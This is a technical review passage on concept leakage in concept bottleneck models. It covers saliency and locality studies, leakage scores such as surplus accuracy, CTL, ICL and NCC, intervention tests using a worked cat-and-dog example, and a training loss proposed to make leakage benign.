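An encoder can also predict a concept correctly without using the pixels that show it. Margeloiu and colleagues looked for this with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. On the bird photographs, the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg. Independent models had the same fault as joint ones, so the label loss can't be the main cause. Three saliency methods gave similar maps, but Margeloiu and colleagues still suspected that such methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks.

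Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, traced much of the problem to the species-wide concept labels in the bird data. For comparison, they made images of three playing cards, with one concept for each card in the pack and the type of poker hand as the label. When the cards varied freely, 70% to 80% of the positive saliency for most concepts fell on the correct card. When each type of hand always used the same three cards, so that the two and four of hearts, for example, always appeared together, most of the saliency maps highlighted the wrong places. The four of clubs, which appeared in two types of hand, was an exception. Experiments on chest x-rays led to similar conclusions. So the 2021 maps don't show that CBMs in general ignore the relevant pixels, and at least one saliency method can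 find the right region when the training data make it identifiable.

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, avoided saliency maps and changed the images themselves. They call the part of an image that is enough to determine a concept its local region. If an encoder g relies only on that region, changes elsewhere shouldn't affect its prediction. They measured the largest effect that such changes could have:

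locality leakage = average over concepts j of max |g(x′)_j − g(x)_j|

Here x′ can be any image that matches x inside the local region of concept j. The score is 0 if changes outside the region have no effect and 1 if they can turn a confident "no" into a confident "yes".

Raman and colleagues' test images contained up to eight shapes, each a triangle or a square, and the concepts recorded which shape stood at each position. The shapes were independent, so one could not be used to predict another. Every encoder learned the concepts perfectly, but the score was still at least 0.4 for all of them and above 0.9 for those with seven layers. Deeper convolutional networks did worse even with the same number of parameters, although this pattern did not hold for simpler, fully connected networks.

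These scores are a worst case, because an algorithm searched for the most damaging changes and could produce images unlike any real one. Ordinary changes had far less effect. Blacking out a shape changed a seven-layer model's predictions for that shape by 0.50 on average, while blacking out a different shape changed them by only 0.05.

Blacking out parts of the bird photographs did reveal a problem. Hiding the part that a concept describes changed the prediction by 0.113, and hiding an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. For a model with machine-made concepts, the figures were 0.053 and 0.052. The encoder could predict the colour of a blacked-out tail, presumably from the rest of the bird. On photographs of everyday objects, where concepts occur in more varied combinations, the difference was larger (0.144 against 0.095). *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) includes heat maps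 in which most concept predictions from earlier models with machine-made concepts depend on the wrong regions, but these are selected examples.

Raman and colleagues also prove that correlated concepts let an encoder take this shortcut with little error. Suppose five other concepts are clues to tail colour. Each clue is available in half of the photographs, independently of the others, and is right 95% of the time. An encoder that ignores the tail can then keep its error to about 8%, with 5% from wrong clues and 3% from photographs with no clue.

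Failures of locality are distinct from concept leakage, despite the name of the locality score. An encoder that infers tail colour from the breast and is always right outputs the true values, so nothing leaks. Two existing scores for impure concepts were almost the same for Raman and colleagues' shallow and deep models. Adding a side channel, which others had proposed as a remedy for leakage, did not improve locality. But both problems make explanations misleading in a similar way. A user who corrects the tail colour after looking at the tail may be changing a value that the model inferred from the breast.

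### From possible leakage to the amount in a real model

The experiments show that leakage can occur under every common way of training a soft CBM, and that it is common when the concept list is incomplete or λ is low. The amount in a particular deployed model can't be inferred from these results, because leakage varied with λ, the number of concepts, the range of the outputs and the form of the label predictor, and the researchers often chose extreme conditions to make the effect visible. Measuring leakage in a deployed model requires true concept values for that model's own inputs, which are usually missing.

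Whether a model appears to leak can depend on which concept labels are treated as true. The CUB bird photographs have two sets. In Koh and colleagues' majority labels, no two species share the same list of concepts, so the labels identify the species perfectly and no model can exceed their accuracy. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, used the original annotations, which record what one crowdworker saw in each photograph. Their best classifier trained on these annotations identified the species only 37.5% of the time, while common CBMs exceed 70%. The two sets disagree on about 18% of the concept values, so an encoder that agrees with the majority labels much more than 82% of the time must be inferring some concepts from the species.

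The 37.5% isn't a strict ceiling, because crowdworkers make mistakes and a photograph can show differences of degree that a yes-or-no label leaves out. Saralajew and colleagues therefore tested where the extra information came from. Classifiers trained on an encoder's concept scores identified the species 72% of the time when the encoder could use the whole photograph. When each score was restricted to a small patch, the figure fell to 43%, not far above what the annotations support. Adding the label loss raised species accuracy again and made the concepts less accurate, in line with the 2021 findings. Even with small patches, the scores didn't always describe the right part of the bird. With the majority labels, the encoder often used a patch of the head to predict concepts about the wings, body and tail.

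Saralajew and colleagues don't regard all of this extra accuracy as a defect, and they agree with Espinosa Zarlenga that some leakage can be useful when the concept list is incomplete. However, in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove that Espinosa Zarlenga's proposed conditions for harmless leakage do not guarantee that correcting a concept will improve the decision.

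## Scores and controls that measure leakage

Researchers have created several scores that compare true and predicted concept values. Developers can use them to choose between models or training settings. But the scores measure different things, and a model can do well on one and still give misleading explanations.

### Surplus accuracy

The simplest score is the amount by which a model beats the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define it as

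Λ = max(accuracy of the model − accuracy of the best predictor from true concepts, 0)

They tried it on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of ten equally common kinds of clothing. Their CBM had eight concepts, six of which, such as "tops" and "shoes", relate directly to the kind of clothing. Every image falls under exactly one of these six. "Tops" covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, so a predictor that knows only that an image shows a top will be right a third of the time at best. A predictor that knows only which of the six concepts applies can get one kind of clothing right per concept, so its accuracy is at most 6/10, or 60%. The CBM was right 91.2% of the time, so Λ was 31.2 percentage points.

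Calculating Λ requires true concept values and labels, plus an estimate of the best achievable accuracy. Kalampalikis and colleagues estimated this accuracy by training a linear classifier on the true concepts. That works for clothing, but if the label depended on the concepts non-linearly, the estimate would be too low, and Λ could be positive without any leakage.

Concept errors can also hide leakage. If they lowered the accuracy on clothing to 50% and leaked information raised it to 58%, the model would still be below the ceiling of 60%, so Λ would be zero. Λ also can't detect leakage when the concept list is complete, because the ceiling is then 100% and no model can exceed it. The clothing list became complete when the researchers added three seasonal concepts. The score doesn't apply to models with a side channel, which can exceed the ceiling without any leakage through the concepts.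 The researchers' own model reached 92.4% on the eight-concept list with a side channel and 57.1% without one.

### Measuring the information in concept values

Parisini and colleagues measure information instead of accuracy. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) turns the definition of task leakage into a number for each concept i:

CTL_i = max(0, [I(Ĉi;Y) − I(Ci;Y)] / H(Y))

Dividing by H(Y), the uncertainty about the label, keeps the score between 0 and 1. In the cat-and-dog example, the true value of "pointed ears" provides 0.53 of the one bit needed to identify the species. If the encoder's ear score identified the species every time, its CTL would be 0.47. A negative difference is scored as zero, because a value that predicts the label worse than the true concept does is a sign of poor concept learning rather than leakage.

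The interconcept leakage score (ICL) compares pairs of concepts:

ICL_ij = max(0, I(Ĉi;Ĉj) / √(H(Ĉi)H(Ĉj)) − I(Ci;Cj) / √(H(Ci)H(Cj)))

This differs slightly from the earlier definition of interconcept leakage because it relates two predicted values to each other, not a predicted value to the other concept's true value. Shared errors can therefore raise it, for example if the fur and tail scores both drop in blurred photographs. A model's overall CTL is the average over its concepts, and its overall ICL is the average over pairs of concepts.

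Both scores need the true concepts, the labels and the model's concept values for a set of examples. Parisini and colleagues estimate the mutual information from the distances between each example and its nearest neighbours, so they don't have to train anything. An older score, the oracle impurity score (OIS), requires training a small neural network for every ordered pair of concepts, or 12,432 networks for the 112 bird concepts.

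Parisini and colleagues checked the scores against the effect of replacing all the concept values with true ones. Their intervention score is the accuracy of a label predictor trained separately on the true concepts, minus the accuracy of the model's own label predictor when given the true concepts. In one test, two models of computer-drawn 3D shapes both had 100.0% concept accuracy and 100.0% label accuracy. When given the true concepts, one model matched the accuracy of the separately trained predictor, while the other fell 67 percentage points below it. CTL and ICL detected the difference in this pair and in two others. OIS did not, because its value varied too much between repeated runs.

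They then trained soft models and models with logit values at different levels of λ, and calculated how well each leakage score correlated with the intervention score:

| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-number task, weakly related concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Three-number task, strongly related concepts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| 2D shapes, weakly related concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
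| 2D shapes, strongly related concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3D shapes, weakly related concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3D shapes, strongly related concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Bird photographs | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL had a higher correlation than OIS on all eight datasets, and its correlation was statistically significant on each. Parisini and colleagues say ICL has the same advantage, but OIS did slightly better than ICL on three of the shape datasets. A correlation of 0.84 means CTL accounts for about 70% of the variation in the intervention score, while the correlation of 0.49 on skin lesions, the only medical dataset, means it accounts for about a quarter. CTL therefore seems useful for ranking similar models on the same data, but a developer couldn't use it to predict how far a particular model's accuracy will fall when a doctor corrects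 its concepts.

The scores were also close to zero for hard CBMs, as they should be if such models can't leak. But OIS was about as high for these models as for soft CBMs with a lot of leakage.

CTL and ICL have two important limitations. First, they don't detect information that appears only when values are combined. The encoder described earlier, which gives cats two equal scores and dogs two unequal ones, has a CTL and ICL of zero, although the pair of scores identifies the species. Second, they aren't suited to the vectors in concept embedding models. The number of dimensions biases estimates of mutual information, so subtracting the figure for a yes-or-no concept from the figure for a vector is not meaningful. Parisini and colleagues could calculate both scores for the concept probabilities that these models also produce. Those scores fell as concept supervision increased, but the vectors,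 which the label predictor uses, carried more information about other concepts.

The definition of Makonnen and colleagues does cover combined values. They estimate it as a difference:

I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C)

They train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and predicted concepts together. Each classifier's average loss, −log p(correct label), estimates one of the two terms. For the encoder with equal and unequal scores, a classifier given only the true concepts can do no better than a 50% guess, which gives a loss of one bit. Adding the predicted scores can reduce the loss to almost zero, so the estimated leakage is about one bit. However, a linear classifier could not learn to distinguish "equal" from "unequal", and the estimate would show no leakage, so the result depends on the choice of classifier.

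To test the measure, Makonnen and colleagues generated data in which they controlled how many input features influenced the true concepts and how many leaked into the "predicted" concepts. They varied the number of examples (from 500 to 10,000), features and concepts, as well as the amount of noise. In nearly all settings, the estimate fell as they reduced the leakage. It was most reliable with XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. Random forests, another tree-based method, often produced negative estimates, although the true amount of information cannot be negative. This happens when the classifier with more inputs has the higher loss, for example because it has overfitted.

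These tests show that the estimate usually moves in the right direction, but they don't show that its size is correct. The predicted concepts in the main experiment also came from a formula, not a trained encoder. In a smaller follow-up with jointly trained soft CBMs, the estimate fell as λ rose, in line with other findings, but the data were still synthetic. Makonnen and colleagues suggest dividing the estimate by I(Y;X|C), the most that could leak, to make it easier to interpret, but this would require a third classifier.

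### Limits on the number of concepts

When a language model supplies the concepts, there are usually no true values to compare with. *VLG-CBM* therefore limits how many concepts a model can use. Its number of effective concepts (NEC) applies to linear label predictors and needs only their weights:

NEC = number of non-zero weights / number of classes

The fewer weights the label predictor has, the harder it is to reconstruct the original network from random concepts in the way described earlier. Researchers retrain the predictor with increasingly strong penalties on its weights, then compare models at the same number of effective concepts (NEC). *VLG-CBM* concluded that this controls leakage effectively.

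De Santis, Tong and colleagues point out in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) that NEC is too restrictive when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in the whole model, although one class may need different concepts for different images. Their number of contributing concepts (NCC) instead counts the concepts that matter to each prediction. A concept's contribution to a class is the absolute value of the product of its logit and its weight. NCC is the smallest number of concepts whose contributions make up a given share of the total, usually 95%, and this number is averaged over images and classes.

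For example, one of their models recognised a great grey shrike with these concept contributions: "black mask across eyes" 4.64, "gray body with white underparts" 1.75, "white wingbars on gray wings" 1.60, "dark cap with pale cheek" 0.30, and "light gray body, black wings" 0.23. The other 273 concepts added up to 0.0. Ignoring those, the first three concepts make up 94% of the total and the first four 97%, so the NCC for this prediction is 4.

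A low NCC makes an explanation short but doesn't guarantee that the concepts match their names. De Santis and colleagues tested this by replacing every concept name with a random word, producing "concepts" such as "bird pizza", and then annotating and training as usual. If a model is just as accurate with random names, its accuracy doesn't depend on the real ones.

The original VLG-CBM method failed this test on the bird photographs. With random words, it came close to the accuracy of an ordinary network (76.7%) at an NCC of about 1.5, so each prediction needed only one or two meaningless concepts. This happened because the method assigns each concept to particular species in advance and, when labeling training images, looks for it only in photographs of those species. A concept marked as present only in photographs of shrikes is almost the same as the label "shrike", whatever it is called.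 This is a milder version of computing a concept from the outcome itself, and limiting the number of concepts cannot fix it.

When De Santis and colleagues annotated every concept on all the photographs, accuracy dropped for both real concepts and random words, with real concepts slightly more accurate at low NCC. They ran the same test on their own method, M-CBM, which splits a trained network's internal activations into simpler features, then uses GPT-4.1, a multimodal language model, to name each feature and label about 1,000 images for it. M-CBM's real concepts gave higher accuracy than random words at an NCC of 3 to 5, but about the same accuracy from an NCC of about 10 upwards.

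This affects how to read comparisons at matched sparsity. The table gives accuracy at an NCC of 5 and, for birds, the average over six levels from 5 to 30. LF-CBM takes its concepts from a language model, and DN-CBM takes them from CLIP:

| Model | Birds, NCC 5 | Birds, average | Skin lesions, NCC 5 | ImageNet, NCC 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LF-CBM | 58.1% | 71.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| DN-CBM | 48.1% | 66.2% | 43.9% | 60.2% |
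| VLG-CBM, annotated on all images | 69.1% | 72.3% | 64.6% | not run |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 74.2% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Ordinary network, no limit | 76.7% | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |

M-CBM was the most accurate CBM in every column, and its advantage was largest when few concepts were allowed. LF-CBM gained 13 points on birds when it was allowed more concepts, so accuracy is hard to interpret without the sparsity level. But five of the six NCC levels in the bird average are 10 or higher, where random words worked about as well as M-CBM's real concepts. The figures at an NCC of 5 are therefore better evidence that the concepts matter. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that leakage remains even at that level, since models with random words are still far more accurate than chance.

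They also tested GPT-4.1's concept labels against the bird dataset's human annotations. The labels matched the annotations 66% of the time when the model saw only the concept's name and a grid of 25 photographs, and 69% when it also saw example photographs of the concept. Showing the photographs one at a time raised agreement to 74%, but would have increased the cost of labelling ImageNet from $370 to $9,250. Some of the disagreement comes from the human annotators' mistakes, and newer models would probably do better.

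Another test replaced a fifth of the example photographs with photographs of a different concept. GPT-4.1 then wrongly reported the original concept in 23% of photographs that showed only the different one, compared with 20% of ordinary negatives. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 293 such photographs the test could easily have missed an effect of a few percentage points.

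A comparison with a weaker labeller suggests that a model can classify accurately even when its concepts are poor. When De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with an open model, InternVL3.5, the AUC for predicting the bird concepts fell from 0.90 to 0.74, but average accuracy on the species fell only from 74.2% to 74.0%. On ImageNet, which has five times as many classes, accuracy at an NCC of 5 fell from 72% to 57%. De Santis and colleagues suggest that leakage may have made up for the worse concepts on birds, where a model needs less information to tell the classes apart.

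### A near-zero score without a bottleneck

Synthetic data, such as the computer-drawn robots of *Measuring What Matters*, avoid the problem of unreliable concept labels. The researchers calculated CTL and ICL for four architectures. They used a deliberately imperfect list of 12 concepts, which had no entry for the feet of 40% of the test robots:

| Architecture | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 |
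| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| ProbCBM (each concept is a probability distribution over vectors) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM (an energy-based model) | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The two robot types are equally common, so a CTL of 0.052 means that, on average, each concept value carries about 0.05 bits more information about the type than the true concept does. The figures come from a single training run, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

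ECBM appears to be the most trustworthy of the four, but, as mentioned earlier, it predicts the label from the image. Its concept values don't affect the prediction until someone intervenes, so training doesn't push label information into them. When the researchers retrained ECBM without the concept terms in its loss, its accuracy rose by about 8 points, which confirmed that the label prediction doesn't need the concepts.

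When a user corrects a concept, ECBM switches to predicting the label from the concept values. On a version of the task with concepts labelled by CLIP, its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 66.2% after at most one concept per robot was corrected. A user who had relied on the displayed concepts to understand the first prediction would have misunderstood how the model made it.

The standard CBM has the opposite mismatch. Its concept values have a CTL above zero, but its decisions didn't use any extra information in the decimals. The researchers trained its label predictor on the true concepts, and rounding the predicted values didn't change its accuracy.

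A leakage score therefore needs a separate check that the decision depends on the concepts. For models with a side channel, Kalampalikis and colleagues propose concept channel importance:

CCI = φc / (φc + φs)

Here φc and φs measure how much the concepts and the side channel each improve the predictions, averaged over both orders of adding them. A CCI near 1 means the model relies mostly on its concepts, and a CCI near 0 means it mostly ignores them. Computing the CCI requires only labels and access to the model, but leaked information counts toward the concepts' contribution, so a model could have a CCI of 1 and still leak heavily.

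### Scores are only as good as the concept labels

Surplus accuracy, CTL and the measure of Makonnen and colleagues all subtract what the true concepts reveal about the label, as does the leakage score that Debole and colleagues use for machine-labelled concepts. If the recorded concept values contain mistakes, these scores can indicate leakage where there is none. Suppose half the animals in a dataset have fur, fur alone determines the label, and an encoder detects fur perfectly. If annotators mislabel a random 10% of the animals, the recorded concept predicts the label only 90% of the time. Surplus accuracy would then be 10 points, CTL would be 0.47, and the estimate of I(Y;Ĉ|C) would be 0.47 bits, although nothing has leaked.

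For the bird photographs, the result depends on which of the two sets of concept labels researchers treat as true. A CBM with 70% accuracy has no surplus with the majority labels, but with the original annotations it has a surplus of 32.5 points over Saralajew and colleagues' best classifier. *Measuring What Matters* found that 72 of 123 papers on CBMs since 2020 used this dataset, so the choice of labels affects much of the research.

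NEC, NCC and the random-word test don't need concept labels, but they can't show whether a particular value matches its name. De Santis and colleagues could check their concept predictions only against labels from the same multimodal model, and they note that high agreement shows consistency but doesn't show that the model learned the intended concepts. Parisini and colleagues suggest testing methods that use machine-made concepts on datasets where people have already annotated the concepts. Using a language model's labels as the reference instead could introduce large errors. If all of GPT-4.1's disagreements with the bird annotators in the one-at-a-time test were random mistakes by the model, its error rate would be 26%. In the fur example, that error rate would make a perfect encoder appear to leak 0.83 bits out of a possible 1.

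## What concept interventions can and cannot detect

Leakage scores compare concept values with labels and with each other. In an intervention, researchers change the values and record how the decision changes, which is closer to what a doctor does when she overrules a model. They correct concepts one at a time or all at once, round soft values to yes or no, or flip a single concept to see which way the decision moves. Only correcting requires true concept values, so researchers can also use rounding and flipping when a language model supplied the concepts.

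### One example, three models

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs. The concepts are "fur", which every animal has, and "pointed ears", which 450 cats and 50 dogs have. Someone who knew only the true concepts could be right at most 90% of the time, by answering "cat" when the ears are pointed and "dog" otherwise.

The encoder misreads the ears in 10% of the photographs. In 600 of the 1,000, it can also identify the species with certainty from features that aren't on the concept list. (Assume that the misreadings and the recognised animals are spread evenly.) Three models treat this extra information differently:

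- One has no leakage and decides from the ears alone.
- One hides the species in the fur score, which is 0.90 for a recognised cat, 0.88 for a recognised dog and 0.89 for any other animal.
- One passes the species to the label predictor through a side channel and leaves the fur score alone.

Both leaky models go by the species when the encoder has recognised it, and by the ears otherwise. In the model with the hidden code, the label predictor computes

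s = 5(ears − 0.5) + 600(fur − 0.89)

and answers "cat" if s is positive. The ear score is either 0.8 or 0.2, so it moves s by 1.5 in one direction or the other, while a recognised species moves s by 6. The model with the side channel uses the same weights, with the species contributing 6 or −6 directly.

| Accuracy | No leakage | Species hidden in fur score | Species in side channel |
|---|---|---|---|
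| No intervention | 82.0% | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| Ears corrected | 90.0% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Ears and fur corrected | 90.0% | 50.0% | 96.0% |
| Scores rounded | 82.0% | 50.0% | 92.8% |

Accuracy falls to 50% because the correction erases the hidden information. Every animal has fur, so the true value is 1 for all of them, and the difference between 0.88 and 0.90 disappears. The new value is also far outside the range the label predictor learned to use. It adds 66 to s, so the model classifies every animal as a cat.

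### Correcting concepts one at a time

Koh and colleagues introduced this test, in which the researcher replaces one predicted concept with its true value in every test example, records the accuracy, and repeats this with each remaining concept. The researcher then plots accuracy against the number of corrected concepts. For the x-rays, Koh and colleagues fixed the order of the concepts in advance using held-out data. For the birds, they corrected whole groups of concepts in random order, and only when the photograph showed the relevant part. They called the bird results optimistic because the simulated experts never made mistakes and all birds of a species shared the same concept values.

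Accuracy that falls as more concepts are corrected is a warning sign of leakage. Havasi and colleagues found this pattern in soft models with sequential or joint training, on both the birds and the hospital records. These models still made mistakes when given the true value of every concept, even though the concept lists were complete. Hard models and independently trained soft models improved with more corrections.

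One of the joint bird models identified the species correctly in 82.1% of photographs but got all 112 concepts right in only 0.1%. The standard hard model had a similar species accuracy, 79.5%, but got all the concepts right in 68.0% of photographs. This is a strict test, since a model with independent errors of 3% per concept would pass it in only about 3% of photographs. Even so, the joint model passed so rarely that it must have used its concept scores for something other than what a reader would take them to mean.

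According to Parisini and colleagues, a poor response to corrections always indicates leakage, but a good response doesn't rule it out. The first claim seems slightly too strong, because a label predictor that has never received true concept values may handle them badly even without leakage. Koh and colleagues also found that corrections helped less when they replaced the x-ray model's three-layer label predictor with a linear one, and they could not explain why. This happened even with independent training, in which the predictor learns from the true concepts and so can't learn a hidden code.

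There is good evidence that a model can respond well to concept interventions and still have leakage. In the example, correcting the ears raises the accuracy of both leaky models by 3.2 points, so a researcher who stopped there would find nothing wrong with either. Correcting the fur score first would reveal the hidden code immediately, but a curve averaged over many random correction orders can hide which concept caused a drop. In the model with the side channel, accuracy would rise even if the researcher corrected both concepts.

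Some researchers nevertheless treat a rising curve as evidence of low leakage. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) trains models with a penalty on excess information and cites their steady improvement under correction as a sign that they "suffer minimal leakage". The paper also reports separate leakage scores, which are better evidence. The shape of the curve alone is a poor guide, as the paper's own results show. The hard models, which it describes as having low leakage, started far below the others and improved slowly over the first few corrections. Parisini and colleagues also warn that concept embedding models with more leakage can respond better to correction than those with less.

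### Correcting every concept and comparing with a ceiling

A more informative test is to correct all the concepts, then compare the model with a separate predictor trained and tested only on true concepts. If that predictor is as good as possible, its accuracy is the highest possible for any decision based on the named concepts alone, which is 90% in the example.

The model's accuracy after correction can be above or below this benchmark. If it is lower, the label predictor has learned to use something that the true concepts don't provide. The model with the species hidden in its fur score falls 40 points short. Parisini and colleagues used this kind of shortfall as the intervention score to check their leakage measures. As with a falling curve, part of a shortfall may occur because the label predictor wasn't trained on exact values.

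Accuracy above the ceiling is more direct evidence of leakage, because no predictor can exceed the ceiling without information beyond the true concepts. Both leaky models exceed the 90% ceiling before any correction, so this comparison detects both. After correction, the model with the side channel reaches 96%. A strict bottleneck whose concept values are single numbers can't exceed 90% after full correction, because only the true concepts remain in it. The extra six points must therefore come from information that the correction did not remove.

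Measuring accuracy again after correcting the concepts can reveal a surplus that concept errors had hidden. Suppose the encoder recognised the species in only 200 of the 1,000 photographs. Without intervention, the model with the side channel would then be right 85.6% of the time, which is below the ceiling, so the surplus accuracy score described earlier would be zero. Correcting the ears would raise its accuracy to 92% and reveal the leak. Measuring again would not reveal the code in the fur score, because full correction erases it.

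The comparison shares the other limitations of surplus accuracy. It needs a good reference predictor, and it can't reveal a surplus when the concept list is complete.

### Rounding soft values

Rounding tests whether a decision depends on the decimals. The researcher changes each score above 0.5 to 1 and each score below 0.5 to 0, then runs the label predictor again. In the example, the model without leakage stays at 82%, while the one with the hidden code drops from 92.8% to 50%. The result for the model with the side channel doesn't change, because rounding affects only the named concepts.

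A drop in accuracy after rounding doesn't prove leakage, however, because fractional scores can also express legitimate uncertainty. Suppose a blurred photograph gives "pointed ears" a score of 0.55 and "vertical pupils" a score of 0.05. Both features are more common in cats, and a label predictor that weighs them equally should predict "dog", since the second score is strong evidence against vertical pupils and the first is only weak evidence for pointed ears. Rounding changes the scores to 1 and 0, which cancel out. The model loses useful information, even though each score described only its own concept.

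Averaging over possible answers reduces this problem. The hard models of Havasi and colleagues draw each concept as a yes or a no according to its probability, predict the label, and average the predictions over 200 draws. For the blurred photograph, the average favours "dog". The model with the hidden code would still fall to 50%, because a fur score of 0.88 or 0.90 produces "yes" in nearly all the draws, and every "yes" leads to "cat". A drop that persists under averaging is therefore better evidence of leakage than a drop under simple rounding, but it isn't conclusive, because a label predictor trained on soft scores may handle values of exactly 0 or 1 badly.

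### Flipping one concept

The researcher can also set a concept to the opposite of its predicted value and check whether the decision changes as expected. Koh and colleagues use this test to explain an arthritis grade in terms of joint space. The test doesn't require true concept values, only an expectation of how the concept should affect the decision. For a router, one could flip "the query is about Rust" and see whether the router chooses a different language model.

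In the example, flipping the ear concept moves all three models' predictions in the right direction, but the size of the change varies. Suppose the encoder has correctly detected a cat's pointed ears but hasn't recognised the species. Changing the ear score from 0.8 to 0 then lowers the probability of "cat" from 82% to 8% in either leaky model. If the encoder has recognised the species, the same change lowers the probability only from 99.9% to 97%, so the ears hardly matter to the decision. Researchers should therefore record the size of the change as well as its direction.

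The test's result also depends on which concept the researcher flips. Setting fur to 0 makes the model with the hidden code answer "dog" with near certainty, even though cats and dogs both have fur. A researcher who tested only the ears would miss this problem.

*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) uses flips on a larger scale, comparing how a model performs when all concept values are correct and when all are deliberately wrong. A model that bypasses its concepts should react weakly to both. The paper's own model lost more accuracy from wrong values than a concept embedding model did, which suggests that its decisions depend more on the concepts. The paper calls this responsiveness but warns against treating it as a direct measurement of leakage. The warning is right, because the model with the hidden code in the example also responds strongly to changes in its fur score.

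Together, the four tests give each model in the example a different pattern of results. A large fall in accuracy under correction or rounding suggests that the concept scores encode extra information, while accuracy above the ceiling after full correction suggests that information reaches the prediction by a separate route. None of the tests identifies the leaked information. Parisini and colleagues note that correction curves can't separate task leakage from interconcept leakage, and that the curves can require heavy computation when there are many concepts and the order of correction depends on the input.

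### The case for benign leakage

A model can thus leak and still respond well to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that this is often the best outcome available and that researchers should try to control leakage instead of eliminating it. As described earlier, he reasons that most concept lists are incomplete, so an accurate model has to get the missing information some other way. He also cites user studies in which people wanted interpretability but prioritised accuracy. Asking a language model for more concepts may not help in specialised fields, where the missing concepts can be hard to put into words or outside what the model has learned.

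He calls leakage benign if it supplies the missing information without interfering with corrections. To define it, he divides the representation of each concept i into a part C̄i that a correction replaces and a residual part Ri that it leaves alone. Write R for all the residual parts together, C−i for the true values of every concept except i, and Ĉ−i for the model's representations of those other concepts. Benign leakage has to meet two conditions:

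- Sufficiency: I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C). The residual parts contain everything that the input can add about the label once the true concepts are known.
- Localization: I(Y;C̄i|Ri,Ĉ−i) ≈ I(Y;Ci|C−i). The replaceable part of concept i adds as much about the label to the rest of the representation as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

Sufficiency would still hold if the side channel in the example contained the species of every animal, but the ear score would then add nothing, and correcting it would have no effect. Localization excludes this case. The true value of "pointed ears" carries 0.53 bits about the species, so the ear score must still add about 0.53 bits when the label predictor already has the side channel.

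### A loss computed under full correction

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss:

L_int = average of Ly(f(g(x | C := c)), y)

Here g(x | C := c) is the model's representation after every named concept is set to its true value, so L_int is the label loss under full correction, weighted by λ_int. As λ_int grows without limit, a standard CBM approaches independent training, while a model with a side channel can also use any information that the correction does not replace.

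He proves that minimising L_int maximises sufficiency under certain assumptions. After full correction, the label predictor receives the true concepts C and the residual parts R. If it is flexible enough, the lowest average loss it can reach is the remaining uncertainty about the label:

H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C)

H(Y|C) depends only on the data, so training can lower the loss only by raising I(Y;R|C), the information that the residual parts add. This can't exceed I(Y;X|C), the upper limit on leakage given earlier, and sufficiency means reaching that limit.

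The proof assumes that a correction cleanly separates the named concepts from the residual parts, so it doesn't show that training will produce localization. To argue that it will, Espinosa Zarlenga relies on the hypothesis that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions when several are available. Using a true concept value where it is supplied is simpler than computing the same information again and storing it elsewhere.

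He has some evidence for this. He trained a network without a concept loss, but overwrote 22 of its internal units with true concept values when computing L_int. The units came to predict their concepts with an average AUC of 0.81, and correcting them improved the network's decisions. Adding L_int to a concept embedding model increased training time by only 10%.

### Results with 22 bird concepts

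The main experiment used the bird photographs with an incomplete list of concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga randomly chose 7 of the 28 concept groups to keep, which left 22 concepts. He trained a leaky model with 500 unnamed values alongside the named concepts and compared it with an independently trained CBM as the non-leaky model.

| | Leaky model with L_int | Non-leaky model |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.31% | 47.61% |
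| Concept AUC | 0.937 | 0.939 |

The leaky model was much more accurate and predicted the named concepts about equally well. It also responded better to corrections. With only some concepts corrected, it was more accurate than the non-leaky model with all of them corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga recognises that this probably indicates leakage, since the fully corrected non-leaky model gives an estimate of the highest accuracy possible from the 22 concepts alone.

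He then asked whether the leaky model used the named concepts in the same way as the non-leaky one. Both models had linear label predictors, so he listed the five values with the largest weights for each species and counted how many appeared on both lists. The average was 4.31 out of 5, not significantly different from the 4.45 shared by two non-leaky models trained from different random starting points. Without L_int, the leaky model shared only 2.01 with the non-leaky one. The high overlap is notable because the leaky model could have chosen any of 522 values. The overlap was also high for lists of other lengths.

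L_int also restored the effect of corrections in other leaky models that had stopped responding to them when the concept list was incomplete. The results were worse when a correction overwrote the leaked information. On animal photographs with only 9 of 85 concepts, jointly trained soft CBMs with L_int started out more accurate than independent ones, but correcting concepts initially lowered their accuracy. On a set of scenes with 717 classes and only about 20 images per class, 75% of the unnamed values had to be switched off at random during training to discourage the models from memorising images. The side channel therefore needs some regularisation of its own, at least when data are scarce.

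### Partial reasons for a decision

These results show that corrections can work despite leakage, but not that the leaky model's decisions depend only on the named concepts. The difference in accuracy means that the leaky model was right and the non-leaky model was wrong on at least a quarter of the photographs. Something outside the 22 concepts must have contributed to many of those decisions.

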